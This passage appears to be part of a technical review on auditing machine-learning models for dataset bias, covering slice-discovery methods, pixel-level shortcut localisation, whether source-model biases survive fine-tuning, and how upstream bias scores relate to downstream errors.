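The algorithm begins by running the model on held-out data and keeping only the examples it got wrong. For each of these, it scores every concept by how much the prediction would change if the concept were overwritten:

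score = (1 − c) × D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c × D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here c is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is its original prediction. ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are its predictions with the concept set to absent and present, respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions. A concept that doesn't affect the label scores zero. The algorithm averages the scores within each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class.

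Next, it clusters the misclassified examples by their predicted values for these concepts. It uses a Gaussian mixture, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points and gives every example a probability of belonging to each cloud. Two extra terms in the training objective push members of a cluster to have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. A cluster might then consist of images showing dark skin that the model failed to detect.

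To name a cluster, the algorithm overwrites concepts again and measures how much each change affects the probability that an example belongs to the cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords. Finally, the algorithm ranks the clusters so that the auditor knows where to start. Clusters rank higher if the model mistakes their members for the same class and if the members resemble one another, and very small clusters rank lower.

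Konforti and colleagues tested this on four datasets with known problem groups. For each group, they found the discovered slice that matched it best and scored the match by the fraction of the slice's ten most typical examples that belonged to the group.

| Dataset and problem groups | K-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.78–0.83 |
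| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.84–0.92 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.82–0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum: pairs of 1s that aren't red, pairs of 2s | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.95–1.00 |

The figures for Domino and for K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that does not use errors, come from ordinary networks. The CB-SLICE figures cover two ways of training the concept model. In MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, the researchers planted the biases by coloring 90% of the pairs of 1s red and making pairs of 2s scarce.

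The CB-SLICE results overstate how well an audit would find unrecorded biases, because in all four tests the list of concepts already included the biasing attribute, such as the background or the color red. Domino's 0.44 to 0.75 is a more realistic guide to what an auditor without such a list could expect. That range is still too high, because the researchers used the known groups to choose the best-matching slice, and an auditor would have to work out which slices mattered.

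CB-SLICE can also help find biases when the concepts are familiar but nobody has suspected their combination. In Waterbirds, most researchers focus on the background. One slice of misclassified land birds suggested that size also mattered: about 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized were water birds, and all the medium-sized birds beside lakes were. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors.

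In other slices, the model recognized every keyword concept correctly but still got the label wrong, usually because the combination was rare. Men with blond hair and without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the relevant CelebA images, while women with the same features made up about 22%. Adding more examples of the combination is the obvious remedy for such a slice. If the model misidentifies a concept, the auditor should look for images that help distinguish that concept from whatever the model confuses it with.

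### Naming slices with a language model

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) searches written descriptions, such as captions or radiology reports, instead of using a fixed list of concepts. It works with any image classifier. For each class, it averages the representations of the correctly classified images, subtracts the average for the misclassified ones, and retrieves the sentences most similar to the difference. These sentences tend to mention things that are present in the correctly classified images but missing from the misclassified ones.

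A language model then reads the sentences and proposes attributes that might explain the errors. For each attribute, LADDER estimates which images lack it and checks whether the classifier does worse on them. The language model reads only text, and using it cost about $28 in total.

One classifier trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, identified about 98% of the affected patients who had chest tubes but about 31% of those who didn't. Chest tubes are a treatment for pneumothorax, so the classifier was worse at finding untreated patients.

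LADDER can also search metadata that an auditor might not think to test. In a mammogram dataset, it found a 19.5% accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. It also found a 10% gap between images with different file settings for whether low pixel values mean black or white.

The method needs relevant text. Model-written descriptions worked about as well as captions for ordinary photographs, but less well than real reports for chest X-rays. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues considered the available image-describing models too weak for mammograms and skin images. Models have improved, but an auditor of skin images should have a dermatologist check a sample of the descriptions before using them.

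If a source model's training data and weights are private but it returns probabilities, a team could use *UNBOX* (2026) to check it for biases. This method generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, has another model describe them, and counts the descriptions that recur. On Waterbirds, a correction based on these descriptions gave 88.6% accuracy for the worst-performing group.

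### Finding where a shortcut is in the image

Sometimes a dataset records an attribute, such as the clinic, but not the visible cues that reveal it, such as lighting or rulers. OSCAR, the pixel-level audit described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, can help find these cues, but it can't discover unrecorded attributes.

OSCAR compares three models: the model under audit, one that predicts the attribute, and one that predicts the label after training on data in which label and attribute are roughly balanced. For each model and image, an attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. OSCAR divides the image into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank across images.

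It then calculates the partial correlation between the rankings of the audited model and the attribute predictor, which is the correlation that remains after removing what the balanced model explains. A high value means the audited model relies on the same parts of the input as the attribute predictor, for reasons that the balanced task doesn't explain.

The tests paired hair color with gender in CelebA faces, fluid around the lungs with sex in CheXpert X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. The researchers planted strong biases. In CelebA, the training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, with only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond as exceptions. Partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets. When the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%, the correlation became negative for CelebA and fell to around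 zero for CheXpert.

These experiments also show that finding an attribute in a model's representation isn't enough to detect bias. For one network on CheXpert, a simple classifier predicted sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.92 after biased training and 0.91 after balanced training, but the balanced model did much better on the worst-performing group.

To test the maps, the researchers used them to weaken the suspicious regions inside the trained model and strengthen the others. For CelebA, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75% with one network and from 17% to 38% with another. For CheXpert, it rose from 26% to 30% with one and fell slightly with the other. The maps therefore seem more useful for cues in a fixed place, such as facial features, than for cues spread across an X-ray. OSCAR also needs roughly aligned images, and skin photographs often aren't aligned.

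Taking one median for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making a separate map for each image and grouping similar maps. The paper also uses ISIC 2019 skin images, and plants a bias similar to the one in the invented dataset by taking 80% of the benign moles from one source collection and 80% of the melanomas from another.

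The models became much less accurate for some combinations of source and diagnosis. The gap between the best and worst combinations was 38 points for one kind of network and 25 for another, compared with 14 and 11 after balanced training.

Achara and colleagues tested whether the groups could guide an inspection. They formed the groups on half of the test images and used each group's error rate to rank the other half by risk. Across their five datasets, the riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors. In one CelebA group, the model got nine of the ten most typical images wrong; nine showed men and eight showed blond hair.

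The evidence that the maps locate the shortcut itself is weaker. Covering the regions the maps marked as relevant to the task reduced accuracy more than covering random regions did, except for one network on the skin images. Covering the suspected shortcut regions had inconsistent effects, and for that network it widened the gap between groups. In skin images, the suspected regions often lay near the lesion or overlapped it, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a highlighted area is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

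### How far a pilot can stand in for the final model

Slice discovery and pixel-level audits describe the model they examine, so a pilot model is useful only if the final model learns similar patterns. LADDER found similar biases in two kinds of network and with several pretraining methods. But OSCAR's maps for CheXpert suggested that one network used cues spread across the X-ray while another used more local ones. It's therefore sensible to run at least two different pilots and repeat the audit on the final model.

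### Checking for false alarms

An auditor who examines many slices will find some with high error rates just by luck. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and each slice has 50 images. About one slice in 40 would have an error rate of 20% or more by chance, so a search through 200 slices would find about five.

The problem is worse when the algorithm uses errors to form the slices, because the slices' high error rates are then partly built in. CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, so every slice starts with an error rate of 100%. The fix is to form the slices on one part of the data and measure their error rates on another part that includes similar examples the model got right. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) treats each slice as a hypothesis and tests it statistically. *CASPER* describes a method by Olesen and colleagues that scores each cluster by how far the predicted probabilities are from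 the outcomes and estimates the uncertainty with the bootstrap.

A cluster may also have no common theme. Ghosh and colleagues criticize Domino for grouping images whose attributes don't fit together, and Konforti and colleagues' results support this criticism. On Waterbirds, about half of the ten most typical images in a Domino slice belonged to the matching problem group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. An auditor who looked only at those ten would badly misjudge the rest, so it's better to also look at a random sample from the slice.

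A method can find a real cluster and still give it the wrong name. For one CelebA slice of misclassified women, Domino's suggested explanation was "man" and another naming method's was "native". A person can check whether examples fit a proposed description. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) studies, for toxic text detection, how to choose which examples a person should check.

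Even a coherent, accurately named slice doesn't establish the cause of an accuracy gap. Patients with chest tubes may have larger pneumothoraxes that are easier to see, which would produce a gap even if the classifier ignored the tubes. To find out, the auditor could edit the tubes out of some X-rays and see whether the predictions change, or retrain the pilot on data in which tubes are equally common with and without the disease. If the classifier does rely on the tubes, the auditor can record them as a new attribute and measure their utility and detectability.

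## Judging whether the source's bias will survive fine-tuning

An audit can show that a source dataset offers a shortcut, and tests of the source model can show whether the model learned it. A team adapting the model also needs to know whether the bias will survive fine-tuning on the new task. Fine-tuning changes a model in response to its errors on the target examples, so a bias that causes no errors on those examples tends to stay.

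### Why fine-tuning can leave a weight unchanged

The simplest case is a linear classifier that converts z, the weighted sum of its inputs, into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). For a target example with inputs x and label y (1 for malignant, 0 for benign), one training step changes the weights w by

−η × (σ(w·x) − y) × x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each change is a multiple of x, so the total change after any number of steps is a weighted sum of the target examples. The span of the examples is the set of all such sums. Salman and colleagues argue that bias can transfer because fine-tuning does not change the source model's weights in any direction perpendicular to the span.

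Suppose a skin-lesion model has two inputs. The first measures how irregular the lesion's border is, with 0 as the average, and the second is 1 if there is ink on the skin and 0 otherwise. In the source data, the lesions that clinicians marked were mostly malignant, and the source model's weights are (1, 3). The target clinic never marks lesions, so the second input is 0 in every target example. For a malignant example with inputs (1, 0), the model gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient step on this example adds 0.27 × (1, 0), and the weights become (1.27, 3). Later steps may bring the first weight to 2, but the second stays at 3 because its input is always 0.

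The adapted model then estimates a 12% chance of malignancy for an unmarked lesion with a fairly smooth border, (−1, 0). Adding ink beside the same lesion raises the estimate to 73%. The target clinic's test images have no ink either, so the usual test would miss the problem.

The same thing can happen if every target image has ink. The second input is then always 1, so it acts like the intercept, a constant that most models add to the total. Each training step changes the ink weight and the intercept by the same amount, so the model can't learn how much of the total should depend on ink.

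A small target dataset always leaves some directions uncovered. If each image is represented by 1,000 numbers and there are 300 target images, the images span at most 300 independent directions. Fine-tuning doesn't change the source weights in the other directions, of which there are at least 700. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can reduce them, but it does so whether or not they are right.

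Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a fuller version for logistic regression, the linear model used here. If training continues until the loss on the target data reaches its minimum, then

final weights = solution set by the target data + part of the source weights perpendicular to the target data

The source therefore has no lasting effect in the directions that the target data cover, so a good source can't correct a bias in the target data. But real training often stops before it reaches the minimum, so some of the source's influence may remain even in those directions.

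Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks, which are not linear. They tinted ImageNet photographs so that tint correlated with object type, fine-tuned pretrained models on these images, and tested them on images without that correlation. The pretrained models were hardly more robust than models trained from scratch that did equally well on the tinted data. They were considerably more robust to unfamiliar tints and upside-down images, which the fine-tuning data did not contain. The source model mattered mainly for inputs unlike the target data, and its biases are likely to matter there too.

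### A planted bias: yellow squares on dogs

Salman and colleagues tested bias transfer by planting a bias in ImageNet. They added a small yellow square to some images in its 118 dog classes, without changing any labels. They trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on this modified dataset and another on the original. They then adapted both to other tasks, such as recognizing birds, food or aircraft, using target data without yellow squares.

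To measure the bias, the researchers took test images that the adapted model classified correctly, added the square, and counted how many the model then got wrong. They needed the comparison model because a square can cause mistakes just by covering part of an image.

The models from the modified source made more mistakes than the comparison models across the target tasks under both fixed-feature transfer and full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning reduced the effect. When Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with other network designs and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the bias again persisted under fixed-feature transfer. Under full fine-tuning, all the other designs resisted it better than ResNet-18 did, so the main results for full fine-tuning may overstate the problem for other networks.

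A dog-related bias can affect a bird classifier even when its last layer is new, probably because the frozen layers don't represent the yellow square separately from dog fur. If the source model learned to use one number in its representation for both, the new last layer may use that number to recognize something furry or feathery, and the square will then affect its prediction too.

Putting squares on more of the dog images made the source model more sensitive to the squares, but the amount of bias that remained after adaptation was not clearly related to how common they had been. Bias transferred even when only a small percentage of the source images had squares. A marker that rare would have low utility, so an auditor can't use low utility in the source to rule out transfer.

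Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding squares to the target images at random, so that the square was equally common in every class. This worked with full fine-tuning but did not fully remove the bias with fixed-feature transfer, presumably because the new last layer couldn't separate the square from everything else the frozen layers had combined with it.

### Natural biases: people, gender and tennis balls

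Yellow squares are unusual, so Salman and colleagues also tested features that occur naturally. They built a source dataset from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which every dog appeared with people and no cat did. They then adapted the model to 485 images of cats and 485 of dogs, all without people. With both methods of adaptation, the adapted model was still much more likely to label a test image "dog" if the image contained people.

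Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, to predict whether a person looked old or young. The biased source had 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. Salman and colleagues adapted the model to three target datasets of 10,000 images each, which were 100%, 80% and 50% women. Each had equal numbers of old and young faces within each gender.

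In all three cases, the adapted model relied on gender more than a model adapted from a balanced source did. This was true even with full fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women, a combination that had removed the yellow-square bias. One possible reason is that the source and target tasks were the same. The source model already predicted age reasonably well, which left fewer errors for fine-tuning to correct. Gender may also be harder to separate from signs of age than a yellow square is from an animal.

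The researchers had strengthened the biases in these sources, but their last experiment used ordinary ImageNet, in which a round yellow shape is a strong clue for the class "tennis ball". They adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class, and pasted the shape onto CIFAR-10 test images. The adapted models' predictions shifted heavily toward particular CIFAR-10 classes, while those of models trained from scratch stayed almost evenly spread. A chain-link pattern had a similar effect, and both cues also affected models adapted to several other datasets.

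Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images did not remove these responses, so a large target dataset doesn't help much if it contains few examples of the relevant feature. However, the pasted shapes are artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often the remaining sensitivity would cause mistakes in ordinary photographs.

### When full fine-tuning overwrites a bias

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky always retrained every layer of a ResNet-50, and they repeated each experiment five times. Their biased source model was an extreme case, trained only to tell men from women in CelebA. For comparison, they trained three less biased source models to recognize hats, bangs and whether a person was chubby.

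They adapted the models to 11 other CelebA attributes, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as the gap between a model's false positive rates for men and women. For "bags under the eyes", the false positive rate is the share of people without bags whom the model labels as having them. The gender-trained source gave a larger gap than any of the three comparison sources for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). For the other seven, at least one comparison source gave a gap as large or larger.

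Two properties of an attribute helped explain the difference. Transfer was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, because using gender still helped the model. It was also more likely when gender was more salient than the attribute, meaning easier for a network to learn. To measure salience, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on images in which gender and the attribute always matched, then tested it on images with all four combinations of the two to see which it had learned better. Both effects were statistically significant, but the analysis had only 22 observations and the confidence intervals were wide.

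Wang and Russakovsky also varied the number of target images from 16 to about 130,000. For earrings, the gender-trained source and the comparison source produced about the same gap at around 512 images. For bags under the eyes, which were less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took about 4,096. With small target datasets, models trained from scratch were less biased than those using transfer learning, but also much less accurate.

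More target data can also widen the difference in bias between models fine-tuned from different sources. In a separate experiment, Wang and Russakovsky selected COCO images in which the objects strongly predicted the person's gender. Increasing the target dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference in bias between models fine-tuned from a gender-trained source and from a comparison source. They suggest that the model kept using gender because the new images had the same skew as the old ones.

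### Changing the mix of target examples

A modest change in the target data can reduce bias considerably. Wang and Russakovsky set up a test in which only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. They fine-tuned MoCo, a model pretrained without labels, on 1,024 images with different proportions.

| Women's share of training images with bags under the eyes | AUC | Difference in false positive rates |
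|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | 46 points higher for men |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points higher for men |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points higher for men |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% nearly halved the bias without lowering AUC. AUC dropped slightly at 40%, as expected, because the test data kept the original correlation and a model that used gender less lost some predictive information. With only 128 training images, reducing the bias took a larger change in the mix. The method requires collecting more images of the rare combinations, although reweighting the existing images gave part of the benefit.

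The target data originally had a strong gender correlation of their own, which may have caused much of the 46-point gap, so these results don't measure how much inherited bias the change removed. A reduction is useful to a team that wants a fair model, wherever the bias came from, but an auditor who wants to know whether the source is responsible would get better evidence from the comparison between gender-trained and other sources.

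### When the source lacks some kinds of example

Under-representation can transfer too. Wang and Russakovsky created 12 tasks whose positive label covered two kinds of example, such as "light hair" for both blond and brown hair. One source model had learned to recognize only the first kind and another only the second. They fine-tuned both models on the same data, with equal numbers of each kind among the positive examples, and compared their AUC on the second kind. With 128 target images, the model that had learned only the first kind scored 0.124 lower on average. With 1,024 images, the difference fell to 0.036.

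They then started with target data in which only 10% of the positive examples were of the missing kind. Raising this share to 30% was enough to match the better source in six of the 12 tasks with 128 images, and in eight with 1,024.

A more realistic test used Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of photographs of household objects. The target set had 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO. A model pretrained on ImageNet had the correct label among its top five predictions for 8.4% of the Dollar Street objects, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on GeoDE, a more geographically diverse source. When Dollar Street's share rose to 20%, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%. Including about 13 more Dollar Street images therefore improved accuracy more than switching to GeoDE did, although accuracy was still poor.

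### Which conditions favor persistence

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This explains only part of the difference, since several of the biases also survived full fine-tuning.

| Source bias | Target data | Fixed-feature transfer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares on dogs | No squares | Persisted | Persisted, but less |
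| Yellow squares on dogs | Squares equally common in all classes | Partly persisted | Removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender with age | Only women | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender with age | Equal numbers of men and women | Persisted | Persisted |
| Round yellow shape with tennis balls | No tennis-ball class | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender, for 11 other attributes | Men and women, 1,024 images | Not tested | Persisted for 4 of 11 |

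In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the biases that survived full fine-tuning involved features that were absent from the target data or never varied in it, except in the balanced age experiment. Wang and Russakovsky's target data always included both men and women, so fine-tuning had examples that could correct the source's bias. The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. A source's bias is more likely to persist when layers are frozen, there are few target examples, the relevant feature never varies in the target data, or the target dataset has the same correlation as the source.

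These conditions don't guarantee an outcome. The balanced age experiment shows that a bias can persist even when all layers change and the target data look right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, for a hair-color task, fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 64 carefully balanced examples made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA. Their result concerns bias in the target data, but it suggests that the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

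### Evidence from language models

The earlier experiments used fairly small image networks. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have 7 billion and 11 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating every combination with three random seeds. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when an irrelevant number appears in the question.

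Models with the same pretrained starting point had more similar results than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for clearer groups, was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by starting point, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is low, so models within each group still varied a lot.

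Their main experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, so the biases may have been more likely to persist than under full fine-tuning. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that their developers had fully fine-tuned. The models differed in design as well as training data, so the researchers can't attribute the biases to the source datasets alone.

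Later training can add bias, so a biased adapted model doesn't prove that its source was biased. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B through several stages of training and found that its total bias score rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% at the end. Most of the increase came from what the paper calls shallow bias, while deep bias rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

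In other cases, the source made little difference. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that different CLIP models converged to the same representations when researchers adapted them to the same language model, which made their original biases largely irrelevant.

### Evidence from medical images

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention heads to determine how to combine them. In a model pretrained on ImageNet, one head concentrated on the corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they replaced the text with realistic texture, the head concentrated more on the lungs. The head still concentrated on the corner in 121 of the 123 images after full fine-tuning, and in 122 after they retrained only the last two layers and the classifier.

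Muhumuza and Kalenzi show that an internal behavior can survive fine-tuning, but not that it biased any diagnoses. Their evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that fine-tuning almost certainly preserves the shortcut. They fine-tuned on only 200 images. When they disabled the head in two other fine-tuned classifiers, predictions for images with the corner pattern changed no more than predictions for the rest, and disabling three heads in one of those classifiers gave the same result. They argue that other parts of the network also carry the information, but the classifiers may have barely used the text.

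Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They froze its image network and trained 17 linear classifiers, or probes, on the outputs of the network's successive parts. One task was to detect pneumothorax, with chest drains as the suspected shortcut. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them. The gap was much larger for an earlier network trained directly on the same dataset, which had AUCs of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

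The probes' confidence on images with and without drains began to diverge only near the end of the network. In another dataset, possible signs of a scanner-related shortcut appeared much earlier. This fits earlier experiments in which networks detected artificial noise in early layers and small objects in later ones. However, the scanner result is very uncertain, because one scanner maker's test images included only four cases of pneumothorax. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, three were labeled "no drain" but had visible drains.

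The MedCLIP study is most useful as evidence that a frozen medical model can give a new classifier access to a shortcut, and that an auditor may need to examine more than the last layer. It can't show whether a source bias survives full fine-tuning, because the image network stayed frozen. It also can't show that the drain shortcut came from the source, because drains and pneumothorax occurred together in the target data, and the new probes could have learned the association there.

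Fine-tuning can reduce bias much more effectively when its objective targets that bias. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten pathology models to reduce the influence of an image's medical center on their representations. Its robustness index measures whether an image's nearest neighbors in the representation tend to share its tissue or cancer type rather than its medical center.

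*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained pathology models to be less sensitive to stains and scanners. The average robustness index rose for every model, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and tended to approach 0.9. On one dataset, however, the nearest neighbors became slightly less likely to share a biological class.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes that the effect of adaptation depends on what the training leads a model to keep or suppress, as well as on how many layers change. It also warns that a scanner or hospital can be associated with real differences in disease severity, so making a model ignore it may remove useful information.

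### Probing the frozen representation for the attribute

Before fine-tuning, an auditor can train a linear probe on the source model's frozen representation, as SPLIT does, to test whether the representation contains a suspicious attribute such as the camera. It is best to train a separate probe for each diagnosis, as with G-AUDIT.

The images for this test must vary in the attribute. If the target clinic never uses ink, its images can't show how the model represents ink. The auditor would need images from elsewhere, or could edit ink into copies of the clinic's images and see how much the representations change.

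With fixed-feature transfer, the new last layer is a linear classifier, like a linear probe. If a well-trained probe can't recover the attribute from the last representation, the new layer probably won't be able to use it much either. A failed probe is less reassuring with full fine-tuning, because the network can learn to detect the attribute again if it is associated with the label in the target data. A team that plans to retrain only the last few layers should also probe the output of the last frozen layer.

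Even if the probe recovers the attribute, the model may not use it. Repeating the test with an untrained network gives a baseline, since a probe may recover simple properties such as brightness from almost any network. An auditor can also check whether an image's nearest neighbors in the representation share the attribute. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* found that, for nine of the ten models it tested, an image's 200 nearest neighbors were more likely to share its medical center than its cancer type. An attribute that dominates the representation this much deserves more attention than one a probe can barely detect.

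### Counting target examples that break the correlation

The next check needs only the target labels and attributes. Suppose the invented skin-lesion dataset is now the source, and its model has learned to associate clinic B's camera with malignancy. A third hospital, also invented, has 1,000 images for fine-tuning, 20% of them malignant. It might have any of these datasets:

| Target dataset | Camera A: malignant, benign | Camera B: malignant, benign | Likely effect of fine-tuning |
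|---|---|---|---|
| Only camera A | 200, 800 | 0, 0 | Little correction of the response to camera B |
| Same pattern as the source | 80, 720 | 120, 80 | Reinforces the shortcut |
| Same malignancy rate for each camera | 160, 640 | 40, 160 | Best chance of removing the shortcut |

Malignant lesions from camera A and benign lesions from camera B contradict the source's correlation. The dataset with only camera A has 200 malignant lesions, but the model can't learn from them how to treat an image from camera B. An auditor should therefore count each of the four combinations of camera and diagnosis and compare the malignancy rates for the two cameras.

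The published experiments don't provide a reliable minimum amount of fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky needed about 512 images in total for one attribute and 4,096 for another, including examples that supported the correlation. A team can look for its own threshold by fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data and checking whether the bias levels off.

The recorded attributes may also miss an important difference between the target data and the images the model will later receive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used dataset classification to separate images that resembled the fine-tuning data from those that didn't. An auditor could use this method to compare the target data with a sample of images from where the model will be used. An inherited bias is most likely to appear on the sampled images that least resemble the target data, so these are good candidates for labeling and adding to the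 target data.

### Comparing with a model from another source

The most informative check is to adapt a second source model in the same way and compare the results. Ideally, the second model has the same design and a similar size but was trained on data without the suspected bias. A small trial is enough at this stage, and training only a new last layer for each model takes the least compute. That trial may overstate how much bias will remain after full fine-tuning, so if the team plans to use full fine-tuning, a promising but suspicious source should also be tested that way.

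In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) show why this comparison matters. They pretrained 22 image networks on chest X-rays, some with the hospital's natural mix of patients and some with equal numbers of images from each racial category. They froze these networks and another with random weights, trained a classifier for each of 13 findings, and compared false positive rates between racial groups within each of two hospitals.

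| Source of the representation | Median difference between the highest and lowest group |
|---|---|
| Natural mix of patients | 8.9 percentage points |
| Race-balanced data | 9.6 percentage points |
| Random weights | 9.3 percentage points |

Balancing the source's mix of patients didn't reduce the difference, which was just as large in a network that hadn't been pretrained. An auditor who tested only a model from the unbalanced source might have blamed the patient mix. Lotfinia and colleagues found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. They suggest that developers first examine the decision threshold (the score above which a model reports a finding), which was the same for all groups.

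The comparison needs test examples in which the attribute varies independently of the label. For a visible marker such as ink, the auditor can add it to test images and count how many predictions change, as Salman and colleagues did with the yellow square. If ink changes far more predictions in models from the suspect source than in models from the other source, the suspect source is probably responsible. If it changes equally many in both, the target data are a more likely cause, or the ink may be hiding part of the lesion.

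Chance can also make two models differ. Itzhak and colleagues found that some bias scores varied considerably when they changed only the random seed. The auditor should therefore adapt each source several times, with the same target data and training settings, and check whether the difference between sources is larger than the variation between runs.

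## Using bias measured in a pretrained model to predict bias after adaptation

Adapting several source models and comparing the results takes compute and labeled target data. A team that can't inspect the source data may hope to save time by scoring the pretrained model for bias and accepting or rejecting it on that score. Researchers call such a score an upstream or intrinsic measure because it describes the model before adaptation. A downstream or extrinsic measure describes the adapted model's errors or decisions on its real task.

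Researchers might use a pretrained model's bias score to predict which groups the model will treat badly after adaptation, which of several models will be least biased, or whether a repair to the pretrained model will last. The evidence is better for some of these uses than for others, and researchers have sometimes used data on one to draw conclusions about another.

### One measure of each kind

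MaxSkew is an upstream measure for image-text models such as CLIP. The auditor takes a collection of face photographs and a description that mentions no group, such as "a smart person", and has the model retrieve the k images that fit it best. Then

MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(share of the k images / share of the collection)

Suppose half the collection shows men and half shows women, and men appear in 600 of the top 1,000 images. The value is ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for men and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for women, so MaxSkew, the larger of the two, is 0.18. It would be 0 if the results matched the collection. Auditors usually average the score over many descriptions, which hides the direction of the bias, because 600 women would also have given 0.18. The highest possible score is 0.69 for a group that makes up half the collection and 2.3 for one that makes up a tenth.

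The gap in false positive rates is a downstream measure of bias for classifiers. Suppose a website fine-tunes a language model to flag toxic comments. If the model flags 300 of 2,000 harmless comments that contain the word "gay", the false positive rate for those comments is 15%. If the rate for all harmless comments is 5%, the gap is 10 percentage points, and harmless comments that contain the word are three times as likely to be flagged as harmless comments overall.

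### Word associations and errors in applications

The first large comparison of the two kinds of measure used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested the most common upstream measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT takes a word such as "engineer" and subtracts its average similarity to female words from its average similarity to male words. It then compares this difference between two sets of words, such as words about careers and words about family.

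The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, measured WEAT each time, and trained a model for a real task on top of the frozen embeddings. The tasks were coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they found no correlation between WEAT and bias in the task that held in all conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec embeddings, but there was none for fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with gaps in recall was positive when they altered the finished embeddings and negative when they altered the text used to train the embeddings.

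The two measures covered different words, which was part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 in F1 between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and those that didn't.

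The correlation between upstream and downstream bias measures also depends on the data used to calculate them. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an upstream measure that had correlated strongly with several downstream ones when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When the upstream measure came from a different dataset, the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). Published scores from standard benchmarks almost always come from a different dataset than the team's target data, because the publishers didn't have that data.

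### Fine-tuned language models

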